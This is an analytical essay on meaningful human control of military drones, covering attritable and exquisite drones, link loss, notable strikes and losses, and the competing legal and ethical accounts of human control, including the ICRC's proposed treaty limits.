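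Trained crews can make the same mistake. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. The system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification had failed, and the organisation habitually defaulted to the automated settings. Automation bias therefore only partly explains the accidents, but they show that a person at the controls of a missile system won't necessarily catch its errors.

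### Does a busy pilot's approval amount to control?

Suppose a CCA proposes a target while the pilot supervising it is dodging a missile. The pilot glances at the symbol on a tablet and taps "approve". A human has authorised the weapon, as the Air Force promised. But if the pilot would have approved any target, the approval had no effect on which aircraft the CCA's missile hits.

A pilot's approval works as a check only if the pilot would refuse some of the wrong targets. To do that, the pilot needs information the drone's software hasn't already used, such as a radio call from a friendly pilot who is off course or possibly a reading from the fighter's own radar. A second screen that repeats the drone's track adds no new information. The pilot also needs time to compare the evidence, and 15 seconds may not be enough for someone who is also fighting.

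Refusing to fire also has to be an acceptable choice, and attritable drones make it easier. If an unclear contact might be hostile, a pilot can hold fire and let the drone take the risk, since losing it costs money but no lives. Holding fire is much harder when the drone is defending the pilot's own aircraft, because the low tolerance for losing the crewed fighter would then drive the decision to fire, however willing the commander was to lose the drone.

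Even a hurried approval stops a drone from starting an attack that nobody knows about, and it identifies someone who can later explain the decision. A pilot may also notice a gross error in a second or two, such as a target in the middle of a friendly formation. But the claim that approval gives a pilot control is still unproven for the conditions CCAs are supposed to fight in, because the published flights have mostly involved one drone, simulated targets and no enemy. The Air Force could test the claim in simulators by planting wrong targets and counting how many of them pilots reject as their workload rises.

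Many engineers would reply that people exercise control mainly through decisions made before the fight, when commanders have time to think, rather than by pressing a button. *GURU (2026)*, a paper on automating engineering and flight operations, describes the aim as moving people from continuous piloting to setting the mission's intent and constraints, handling exceptions and giving authorisation. Commanders can limit where a CCA may fire, at what, for how long and with how many weapons. A rule that forbids shots west of a certain line will protect friendly aircraft there even if the pilot is too busy to look at the tablet.

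This reply is mostly right. A narrow limit applies to every shot, however tired the operator is, provided the software enforces it and has the drone's correct position. Limits also suit air combat unusually well. Inside Unmanned Systems notes that civilians are unlikely to be flying jet fighters in a war zone, and that mistakes are more likely when the targets are people on foot or light vehicles. Airliners and friendly aircraft could still be hit by mistake. CCAs may also be used against ground targets, since Anduril has already checked the fit of air-to-ground munitions on the YFQ-44A.

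But the argument supports narrow tasks, and people can easily misuse it to defend broad ones. "Attack that bomber" leaves the choice of target with the pilot, while "Clear this area of enemy aircraft" hands much of that choice to the software, even though the pilot set the area. Limits also can't cover an event that no planner foresaw, such as a defecting pilot flying towards friendly lines to surrender. Someone with a few spare seconds might understand what is happening. It is better to combine tight limits with the pilot's approval, and to give each pilot few enough drones that they have time to assess a target before approving an attack.

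### What happens when the link fails

The Air Force says that a human operator will have command and control of a CCA at all times. No air force can guarantee that, because an enemy can jam the link. A pilot may also choose to stop transmitting, since radio signals can reveal an aircraft that is trying to avoid detection. Attritable drones will probably lose contact often, because commanders can risk them in heavily defended airspace.

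Drones can keep flying and coordinating after contact is lost. *GURU* describes CODE, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. Some of its trials took place with communications offline and GPS unavailable. These trials do not show that anyone still controls the drones' weapons once contact is lost.

What happens to the pilot's authority depends on the orders the drone already has:

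- It goes home or circles until contact returns. Many drones already do this. The pilot's authority to start an attack lapses, and nobody has to guess what the pilot would have wanted.
- It continues with tasks that need no weapon, such as watching with its sensors or acting as a decoy.
- It completes an attack that the pilot approved before the link failed. A human chose the target, but nobody can cancel the attack if the target turns out to be friendly.
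- It finds and attacks a new target within limits that a person set earlier, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the directive.

The last option would break the Air Force's promise as written, but Inside Unmanned Systems expected CCAs to complete missions where signals don't reach. It also expected software to classify possible targets and determine whether it had authority to kill them when drones were at the edge of communications or too numerous to control. That forecast was about military drones in general and was not Air Force policy.

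The simplest rule that keeps the promise is that a CCA without a link may not start a new attack. This has a serious military disadvantage, because an enemy could stop the drone from starting attacks just by jamming its link. Commanders in a losing fight would be under great pressure to relax the rule. A partial compromise would be to let the pilot's approval remain valid for a short time. If the link failed after a pilot approved an attack, the drone could, for example, have 20 seconds to fire at that particular aircraft before it had to break off. A shorter period would leave less time for the situation to change after the pilot's decision.

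Handing over control can also go wrong. A ground operator may still have a satellite link when the pilot's radio fails, but may not know, as the pilot does, that a friendly aircraft has just entered the area. If both can authorise weapons, the drone needs a rule for whose commands take priority. Each may also assume that the other is watching the drone if they can't tell who still has contact with it. Crews need to settle these questions before take-off, and decide what the drone may do if it loses contact with both.

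## Exquisite drones and the cost of a wrong action

The US Air Force wants one pilot to supervise several CCAs, whereas dozens of people support a single MQ-9 Reaper. The Reaper's crew and support staff have a good chance of catching a mistake before the aircraft fires a missile. But this oversight depends on a steady satellite link, which newer exquisite drones may not have.

### The people behind a Reaper

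A Reaper has a crew of two, who usually sit in the United States. The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, while the sensor operator works the cameras and guides the weapons, according to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper*. A second crew near the runway handles take-off and landing. According to Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, a mission intelligence coordinator passes information between the crew and the unit they are supporting, imagery analysts at another site watch the live video, and an air operations centre decides where the drone goes.

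Who approves a strike depends on the mission. When troops need help, a specialist who directs air strikes from the ground, called a joint terminal attack controller, radios the crew and clears the attack. For other strikes, a commander with the authority to engage approves the target, with advice from intelligence staff and military lawyers. The pilot then releases the weapon. If it is a laser-guided missile, the sensor operator keeps a laser on the target until the missile hits, and can sometimes steer it away if a civilian appears.

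Flights can last more than 20 hours, so crews work in three shifts. If the crew on duty isn't qualified to strike, a qualified pilot takes over before anyone fires, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards*. The new pilot may know less about the last few hours than the pilot they replace.

Zenko's *The Coming Future of Autonomous Drones* (2012) put the staff needed for one patrol, a round-the-clock watch over one area, at 168 to 190 people. About 40 percent of them processed video and signal intercepts or supported those who did, and the rest worked at the two control sites. Far fewer people watch the target at any one moment, because the total covers every shift and includes mechanics and administrators. According to *Time*, pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15 percent of the people behind a Predator or Global Hawk patrol.

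In May 2026 the Air Force told senators that it could still fly 56 Reaper patrols worldwide (Air Force Times, 2026). Those patrols would take about 10,000 people at 2012 staffing levels.

### Is the Reaper becoming attritable?

Published prices for the Reaper vary widely, partly because they cover different equipment. The Air Force's fact sheet gives $56.5 million in 2011 dollars for four aircraft with a ground station and satellite link, or about $14 million per aircraft. The last Reapers the Air Force bought cost $16 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*. The latest figure, from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026), is $30 million to $50 million, depending on the sensors and weapons.

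The US continued to lose Reapers in the war with Iran after a ceasefire ended the heavy fighting in early April. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the total at nearly 30 by 20 May, and the count reached at least 45 in August, though the later figure may include older losses that had not been public in May. It also includes Reapers destroyed on the ground by Iranian strikes on bases. According to The Jerusalem Post, a US defence official said in July that Iran had shot down roughly 30.

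Before the war, the Air Force had 165 Reapers and the Marine Corps had 20. The Marines lost none, so all the losses were the Air Force's and amounted to about 27 percent of its fleet. But combat explains only part of the fleet's decline. TWZ (2026) reports that the Air Force had already gone from 231 Reapers to 165 in the year before October 2025. It must have retired most of those 66 aircraft, since known crashes and shootdowns account for only a few.

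The wartime losses and the lack of protective equipment both suggest that commanders are willing to lose Reapers. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who flew them, told Task & Purpose (*The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet*) that nobody had previously thought it worth buying the self-protection pods that General Atomics, the manufacturer, sells for the Reaper, which can carry flares and jammers against incoming missiles. An owner who considered every loss unacceptable would probably have bought them.

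A Reaper is much harder to replace than an attritable drone is meant to be. General Atomics would need two to three years to restart the closed production line, according to *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* (Stassis, 2026). In May the company had fewer than ten new or company-owned Reapers to offer. The Air Force is trying to buy back older ones, and the Senate Armed Services Committee wants the fleet to grow again by 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028*. Commanders now use the Reaper as an attritable drone even though the Air Force cannot easily replace it, and they cannot keep doing so because every loss makes the remaining aircraft scarcer.

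The Air Force wants the MQ-9 Reaper's successor to be attritable. It plans at least 180 Massed Modular Aircraft at about $10 million each, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), and accepts that they will be easier to shoot down than a costlier design. Newdick and Rogoway (2026) write in *MQ-9 Reaper Replacement Requirements Stress A Drone Cheap Enough To Risk Losing* that the service had previously been leaning towards a stealthier and more expensive replacement. A prototype could take roughly three years, according to McDonald (2026) in *USAF moves to accelerate massed modular aircraft development*.

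The $10 million figure excludes sensors and weapons, so comparing it with the $30 million to $50 million for a Reaper exaggerates the saving. The exclusion also matters for human control, because if the Air Force keeps the total price down by fitting poorer cameras, the people who approve strikes will have less information to base their decisions on.

### Why close supervision may not last

The size of the staff is a reason to automate. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that software take over jobs such as take-off, landing and navigation so that one operator could manage several drones. The board still wanted a human to make critical decisions, including whether to release weapons. It also saw many opportunities to automate the analysts' work. Automating that work could weaken a check on the crew without changing who fires, because software would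 select which parts of the video a person looks at.

A Reaper sends video to its crew throughout a mission. In defended airspace, as with CCAs, an enemy can jam the link, and transmissions can reveal the aircraft. More staff can't solve either problem. Revealing a stealthy drone this way would waste the money spent on hiding it from radar. Narrow beams aimed at a satellite are harder to detect, but transmitting rarely is safest.

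Some human control is possible even under radio silence, because a drone can receive signals without revealing where it is. A commander could still cancel an attack, but would have to decide without seeing what the drone sees. The drone could also send a single photograph. At 5 megabits per second, a 500-kilobyte photograph takes less than a second to send, while live video requires continuous transmission. A person could approve a target from the photograph, but it would not show whether someone had just left the target building or was about to enter it.

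Like LUCAS on a preset flight, a stealthy drone needs only flight autonomy to bomb a bunker that planners have already chosen. But it has to find a mobile missile launcher before attacking it, so the crew must risk a transmission, give up the attack or let software choose the target.

An exquisite drone's price can also give its owner a reason to want targeting autonomy. Zenko found no American plans for fully autonomous lethal strikes, but reported that some people thought Reaper-type drones should be allowed to return fire automatically when missiles or fighters attacked them. An owner can accept losing a cheap drone, but automatic self-defence is more tempting for an aircraft that the owner can't replace, although it would allow software to start a firefight with another country's forces.

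### Stealthy combat drones in China, Turkey and Russia

Dean writes that large, high-performance combat drones such as BAE's Taranis, a British stealth demonstrator, are too expensive and capable to be attritable. Apart from the missing crew, losing one would be as damaging as losing a crewed aircraft. Three countries have flown large combat drones with stealthy features:

- China's GJ-11 is a tailless flying wing that can carry weapons internally. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released footage of it flying alongside a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare aircraft.
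- Turkey's Kizilelma, built by Baykar, is a jet-powered combat drone that first flew in December 2022. Baykar announced in November 2025 that it had shot down a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided missile. Exquisite is a debatable label here, because Turkey plans to build the aircraft in quantity.
- Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, built by Sukhoi, first flew in 2019. It weighs roughly 20 tonnes, more than four times a standard Reaper's maximum take-off weight. Russia was believed to have built only a few prototypes when it lost one over Ukraine in 2024.

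These public demonstrations show little about who would choose targets in a war. The Kizilelma hit a real aircraft, a harder test of the missile and radar than the digital targets the American CCAs fired at. But the organisers had put that aircraft there to be shot down. The Chinese footage shows the GJ-11 can fly with crewed aircraft, whose pilots could give it orders over short-range links. It does not show whether they did, or what the drone would do if those links failed.

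### The S-70 that Russia reportedly shot down

On 5 October 2024 an S-70 came down near Kostiantynivka, in a Ukrainian-held part of the Donetsk region. Videos from the ground appeared to show a Russian fighter hitting it with a missile. Ukrainian officials and outside analysts generally concluded that its operators had lost control of it and that the fighter shot it down to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Russia did not officially explain the loss at the time, so a mistake by the fighter pilot is also possible.

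If the usual explanation is right, destroying the drone was rational even though Russia had so few. An aircraft that won't return is worthless to its owner but may still be very valuable to the enemy. The missile only partly solved that problem, because the wreckage fell where Ukrainians could collect it. Investigators reportedly also found the remains of a glide bomb, which suggests Russia was testing the drone in combat or preparing to.

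The United States did something similar in September 2009, when an F-15E fired on a Reaper over Afghanistan. The Reaper's crew had lost control of it, and it was heading towards the border. In both cases, losing control meant that the operators could no longer steer the drone. There is no public evidence that either drone chose a target for itself. But an armed aircraft that its owner can't recall is dangerous even if its software never selects a target, since it can crash into a town or cross a border.

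A fighter flying alongside is an expensive safeguard, and it isn't available when a stealthy drone is alone deep inside enemy territory. It also removes some of the benefit of using an uncrewed aircraft, because the fighter's pilot faces the same air defences. Other safeguards include a programmed route home or an order to crash in a chosen area, but both rely on the drone's software and navigation still working.

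Owners also worry about exposing secrets when a drone crashes on land they can reach. In August 2025 a Reaper's engine failed in the Middle East after 19 hours in the air, and its two-person crew in South Dakota guided it to a forced landing. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* says the military recovered the drone's sensitive equipment and demolished the rest at the crash site. The loss was $23.6 million.

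### Why one aircraft can do so much damage

A Reaper can carry up to eight Hellfire missiles, or a mix of missiles and guided bombs, and the standard version has a range of 1,150 miles. A small one-way drone carries one warhead and usually has a much shorter range. An unnoticed fault in an exquisite drone can also cause harm over many flights.

Suppose an aircraft with eight missiles has a 1 percent chance of flying with a corrupted target list that sends all eight to the wrong places, while eight one-way drones each have an independent 1 percent chance of going to the wrong place. The expected number of wrong strikes is 8 × 0.01, or 0.08, in both cases. The drones have about a 7.7 percent chance of making at least one wrong strike, but more than one is very unlikely. The aircraft has only a 1 percent chance of making any, but if its list is corrupted, all eight strikes are wrong.

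Eight simultaneous strikes are much harder to explain as an accident than one. If a single stray drone would lead to a protest but eight missiles would lead to a war, a larger aircraft carrying eight missiles is more dangerous, even though the expected number of errors is the same. But the larger aircraft is easier to check, because one person can read one target list before take-off.

The value of the aircraft may affect how an adversary interprets an error. A government that detects a cheap quadcopter crossing its border might blame a local commander or even a smuggler. If it detects a 20-tonne stealth drone, it will probably assume that national leaders sent it, since few people can order such a flight. It also can't tell from the drone's path whether a human chose the route or the software was avoiding bad weather. The calm American response to the loss of a Global Hawk in 2019, and similar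 results in wargames, offer only limited reassurance, because they show how a country reacts to losing its own drone, not to seeing another country's armed drone over its capital.

### Whether exquisite drones are the easiest to control

These dangers support the claim that exquisite drones need the strictest human control. The usual reply is that they already have it, because they have the best sensors and the largest staffs. Cantwell told Air & Space Forces Magazine that LUCAS and the first CCAs don't yet have the sensors to run the whole kill chain alone, whereas a Reaper combines video and electronic intelligence on one aircraft. A crew that can watch a house for hours and ask analysts for a second opinion can much more easily refuse a bad target than a fighter pilot who sees it as a symbol on a tablet.

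A large staff can still misidentify a target. On 29 August 2021, American personnel used several drones to follow a white car around Kabul for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State. A missile from a Reaper then killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation. An Air Force investigation blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The extra cameras and hours of video had given the staff more evidence to misread. The investigation also found that a child was visible in the footage about two minutes before the launch.

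A crew also does not guarantee that people assess each target with the same care. After Iran shot down the F-15E in April 2026, Reapers protected one of its crew by striking "military-aged males believed to be a threat" who came within three kilometres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The operators may have had good evidence about each man. But if they chose targets mainly by age, sex and distance, they were applying a rule that a programmer could almost have written, although a person could still make an exception.

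The reply is right about what a Reaper makes possible, but not every exquisite drone shares the Reaper's features. A stealthy drone keeping radio silence may cost more and carry excellent sensors, yet its crew may see almost nothing of what those sensors record. Exquisite drones are the easiest class to control only where the link works and there is time to use it. Over defended territory, the high stakes call for strict control, but the means of providing it are weakest. The owner therefore has to impose control before take-off, by setting narrow targets and firm limits on where the drone may fly, or keep the drone at home.

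## What meaningful human control requires of each class

"Meaningful human control" is the demand that people keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for each use of force. Nearly everyone in the debate can support the phrase, partly because it doesn't specify how much is enough. The main disagreement is about whether control before take-off can ever be enough.

### A British promise

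The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. In March 2013 a defence minister promised Parliament that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". But the Ministry of Defence had written in its 2011 doctrine that letting an uncrewed aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors was "only a small technical step", and would be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 pointed out in *Killer Robots* (2013) that someone sets some of a mission's parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon. The minister's promise could therefore be true of almost any weapon, so the group asked for control that was "meaningful".

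It listed three requirements for meaningful human control. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why anything was suggested as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The group wanted this control over each individual attack. One attack can include several objects, so a commander wouldn't need to approve every lorry in a convoy separately. In the group's view, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need someone to consider the target and its context at the time. Article 36 (2015) told British MPs that control must also be more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

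### Two accounts of what the phrase means

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from the weapons that militaries already use. They imagine a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and a weapon that fires at each press. A human has fired the weapon, but without any meaningful control. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds. Horowitz and Scharre think this pilot does have meaningful control, because the pilot knows the weapon and the situation and judges whether this particular shot is lawful. They propose three conditions:

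1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and operators have trained with it, so that people can control it effectively.

None of these requires the ability to call a weapon back. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that includes Article 36 staff, had demanded full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting every attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown rock. Their think tank, CNAS, said it took no position on whether governments should adopt the concept of meaningful human control (CNAS, 2015).

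In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapt a theory from the philosophy of free will. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. They turn this into two necessary conditions for controlling a machine.

The first, tracking, means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander would call off an attack because children were present, the drone must hold fire when children are present. Getting the right result by luck isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A drone that recognised tanks by the churned mud around them could similarly mistake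 a tractor for a tank.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose programmers know that a drone confuses buses with army lorries but assume the army will allow for that. The officers who launch it accept responsibility but believe that it works. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so there is a responsibility gap. An army could make a rule that the officer is always to blame, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that this may be unfair and hard to enforce in court, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. They care about tracing mainly because someone who knows the risk and feels responsible for it is likely to prevent the harm.

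On their account, an attack can be under meaningful human control and still be unlawful. To gain an advantage, a commander might knowingly use a drone that can't tell soldiers from civilians. The commander may still have meaningful control over the drone, but the attack would be a crime, and it would be clear who had committed it.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Whether an attack is lawful depends mostly on three rules of the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that law, applies them to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025).

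Distinction means attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank generally qualifies by its nature, but a civilian lorry qualifies only by its use, for example while it carries troops to the front.

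Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if it turns out that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

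A drone's class has some legal relevance because of the word "feasible", which means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Flying past a target a second time to look for civilians may be feasible with a drone that the commander can accept losing, but arguably not with one that nobody can replace. The ICRC adds that the rules may require an attacker to use a different weapon if it is available and would let a person step in to reduce civilian harm. On this reasoning, having attritable drones can increase what the law requires of a commander.

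Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC considers each strike on a person or object to be an attack, which starts when a human activates the weapon because that is the last moment a human can apply the law. When activating the weapon, the commander must therefore be satisfied that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active.

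### The Red Cross's limits

Few commanders could meet that standard for a weapon that roams freely. The ICRC has called since 2021 for a treaty with limits that would make it achievable, and it repeated the call in a 2026 edition of its paper. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would restrict the rest in five ways:

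- Targets: only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships.
- Duration and area: limits on how long and how widely the weapon operates.
- Scale: a limit on the number of engagements.
- Situation: use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- Supervision: as far as feasible, a person who can supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off in time. Where this isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

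The longer a drone searches and the more sites its search area contains, the more likely it is that civilians will reach one of them. Suppose civilians turn up at any given radar site at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that they reach at least one of n sites within t hours is 1 − e^(−nt/10). For one site, that is about 10 percent over one hour and 59 percent over nine hours, the longest that a Harpy searches. For five sites over nine hours, it is 99 percent. The risk in the actual strike is lower because the drone would strike only one of the five, but a commander who must answer for every possible strike has to consider them all.

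The ICRC's proposed limits apply only when the weapon selects the target. They exclude drones that lock on to something a person has already chosen, so they don't cover most of the last-stage guidance used in Ukraine.

The ban on unpredictable weapons could be very broad. The ICRC names systems that incorporate machine learning as likely examples, and is most concerned about weapons whose functioning can change after an attack begins. Most image-recognition drones use machine learning. A manufacturer can freeze the software before launch so that the drone does not change in flight, but its user may still be unable to explain why it chose one vehicle over another. A treaty that banned all such drones would affect armies far more than one that banned only those that keep learning.

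The case for banning autonomous attacks on people rests partly on the difficulty of recognising surrender and serious wounds. Large numbers of drones that can't do this might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis. The ICRC says its proposed ban is grounded in present practice, in which militaries use autonomous weapons against objects. The reported test near Bakhmut, in which drones killed two soldiers, suggests this practice is already weakening.

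### Approving each strike

According to Article 36, people should make legal decisions and use "deliberative moral reasoning" for each attack. Some scholars go further and require a human decision close to the time of the attack.

The best argument for this is that the law depends on facts that can change in seconds. Someone who decides just before impact can apply all three rules to what is actually there. They can see whether a soldier is still fighting, weigh the harm to a family nearby and call off the attack if an ambulance arrives.

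Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, opposes autonomous weapons on moral grounds, even if they follow the rules of war better than humans do. One reason to agree is that the law often permits killing that a decent person would avoid. For example, a soldier who may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy conscript may also decide to spare him, which a machine that only applied the rules would never do.

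Human approval can be a formality. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that it may not be enough when AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who want a human in the loop imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. But requiring approval can't ensure that the approver will be as sceptical as he was.

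Taken literally, the rule would also forbid defensive guns and missiles that shoot down incoming weapons too quickly for a human to approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with such systems. Supporters could reasonably exempt weapons that fire only at other munitions, because munitions carry no people. But many of these systems can also shoot at planes, so the exemption would have to depend on how operators set them.

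### Deciding at launch

The alternative is for a person to decide at launch, within limits tight enough that the decision still holds at impact. Deveraux (2026), writing for the US Army War College Press, argues that the Pentagon should define appropriate human judgment for the whole engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar argument by the scholar Mark Roorda that NATO's existing targeting procedures can provide enough control.

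Limiting what a drone can attack, and where and when, gives people more time to think and can make the legal rules manageable. Distinction is much easier if the drone can attack only warships. If no civilians can be within reach of the blast, there is little civilian harm to weigh. Commanders can take precautions by choosing a place and time where the facts are unlikely to change. These benefits depend on keeping the limits narrow.

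Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't always require a last-minute decision, but they doubt that today's procedures are enough. A commander can follow every step and still misunderstand the weapon. The manufacturer can't make up for that misunderstanding because, according to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control when the weapon is used. An officer who accepts a factory-installed target list without knowing what is on it has therefore exercised little control.

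### Judging by results

A third group thinks that the debate focuses too much on procedure. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, recommended that UN talks concentrate on reducing inadvertent engagements instead of on human control. Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that responsibly designed autonomous weapons can make the use of force more ethical. Wood (2025) examines the objection that such weapons can't satisfy the rule of distinction, and calls them a step towards less brutal warfare.

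The case for judging drones by their results is strongest when put in terms of lives. If an autonomous drone attacked the wrong target in 1 of every 100 strikes and a piloted one did so in 3, requiring a pilot would cause two more wrong attacks per 100 strikes. The duty of precaution could require the commander to choose the autonomous drone, since it would do less harm to civilians. The commander would still be responsible for sending it. CNAS (2021) proposed principles for autonomous functions that are meant to preserve human judgment and responsibility, so caring about results needn't mean giving up either.

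The law judges proportionality by what the attacker could expect beforehand, not by how the attack turns out. A reckless attack may be unlawful even if it hurts nobody, and civilian deaths don't by themselves make a careful attack unlawful. The relevant error rate is therefore the one to expect in the conditions of the planned attack, which may be much higher than the rate on a test range.

An error rate is also more useful for assessing distinction than proportionality. Testers can count how often a drone attacks a bus, but there is no agreed number at which civilian harm becomes excessive. Someone still has to judge whether the harm would be excessive, either for each strike or, at launch, for all possible strikes. Good test results are necessary, but they can't replace the human decision that the other two positions call for.

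Whether a commander should approve each strike or decide at launch depends on the target. For a military radar on an empty coast, tight limits set at launch can give the commander nearly as much control as a last-minute approval would. They can't do this when the targets are people, who may gain legal protection after launch through a gesture of surrender.

### Four questions about three drones

The table compares one drone from each class on the same four questions. The attritable example is a CCA that fires an air-to-air missile after the supervising pilot approves a particular track.

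| Question | Expendable: Harpy in autonomous mode | Attritable: CCA with an approved track | Exquisite: Reaper with a live link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone know the target and its surroundings? | The type of radar and the area, but not which radar (disputed) | One track, but often little about what is near it (disputed) | Yes, from live video (disputed) |
| How old is that knowledge at impact? | Up to nine hours of searching, plus the flight there | Usually seconds to a few minutes | Seconds for the picture, possibly hours for what the crew believes (disputed) |
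| Can the attack be stopped? | Only if someone is watching over a working link (importance disputed) | Until the missile leaves, while the link works (importance disputed) | Until the missile leaves, and sometimes afterwards |
| Who answers for it? | The officer who ordered the launch (disputed) | The pilot who approved it (disputed) | The commander who approved it and the crew, each for their own part (disputed) |

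The Harpy's first entry is disputed because it depends on whether knowing a type of target counts as knowing the target. Someone who favours deciding at launch could say it does, if the library and the search area together leave only hostile military radars to attack. The ICRC would accept military radars as targets but stresses that the user probably won't know which one will trigger the strike. That matters for proportionality, because the radar may stand in a field or beside a block of flats. The military advantage is easier to judge in advance. If several Harpies attack radars in one operation against an air-defence system, the ICRC allows the commander to consider what each strike contributes to that operation.

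Horowitz and Scharre's example of a fighter pilot suggests that a pilot supervising a CCA can know enough from a track. But the pilot in their example is deciding about a single missile, while a CCA's supervisor may be flying a fighter and overseeing two drones. Article 36 also wants the operator to know why a system has suggested a target. A symbol marked "hostile" doesn't explain that, although a display that listed the evidence might.

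Article 36 quotes a 2012 British government statement that Reaper targets were "always positively identified as legitimate military objectives". British crews had by then used 293 Hellfire missiles and 52 laser-guided bombs. The statement describes a procedure, and a positive identification can still be wrong, as in the 2021 Kabul strike. That strike also explains the dispute about the age of information, because the crew's picture was current but the belief that the driver was a militant was hours old.

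The Harpy and an air-to-air missile can both be hard or impossible to recall after launch. Horowitz and Scharre think this doesn't matter, provided the user understands how the weapon will behave. The ICRC wants a person to be able to intervene wherever that is feasible, and thinks the law may sometimes require choosing a weapon that allows it. Being unable to intervene is more worrying with the Harpy than with the missile, because far more can change during a nine-hour flight than during a one-minute flight.

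Disputes about responsibility are harder to settle. The officer who launches a Harpy may not know that its target library includes an old military radar that a civilian airport now uses, and the analyst who compiled the library may not know where the drone is going. In that case neither satisfies the tracing condition, even though the officer is the obvious person to hold responsible. A military could fix this by requiring the officer to check the library against the search area before launch.

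Other people can also share responsibility when a CCA's pilot approves a bad target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an airline pilot whose automated system leaves no way to avoid a collision. If the pilot had no fair chance to discover the problem beforehand, responsibility may lie with the people who designed the system. By the same reasoning, if an air force assigns each pilot so many drones that nobody could check their targets, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever chose that number.

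Many people contribute to a Reaper strike, which can make it hard to decide who is responsible for a mistake. Horowitz and Scharre hold that each person answers for their own part. That works when one person was clearly careless, but less well when the analyst, the commander and the pilot each acted reasonably on what the others had told them and the mistake arose from poor communication between them.

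The table would look very different with other examples from the same classes. The answers for a first-person-view drone would be closer to those for the Reaper, and the answers for a stealth drone searching for targets under radio silence would be closer to those for the Harpy. The answers depend mainly on the communications link and the orders, and much less on whether the owner expects the aircraft back.

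### Is the phrase too vague to guide design?

Even people who take meaningful human control seriously have complained that the idea is vague. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition it could become an "empty platitude". In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people used the phrase without saying whether humans should control the whole weapon system, its critical functions or each individual attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that even supporters of the requirement haven't agreed on what it entails. A manufacturer told only to provide meaningful control could deliver a video link, an abort button or a longer training manual and claim to have complied.

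General standards can guide design once someone makes them specific. The law of war already relies on general words like "feasible" and "excessive". In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment. The first two are easy to turn into design limits. A drone could be designed so that it cannot arm itself more than 30 minutes after launch or outside a boundary on a map, and cannot take off until a named officer has entered both limits.

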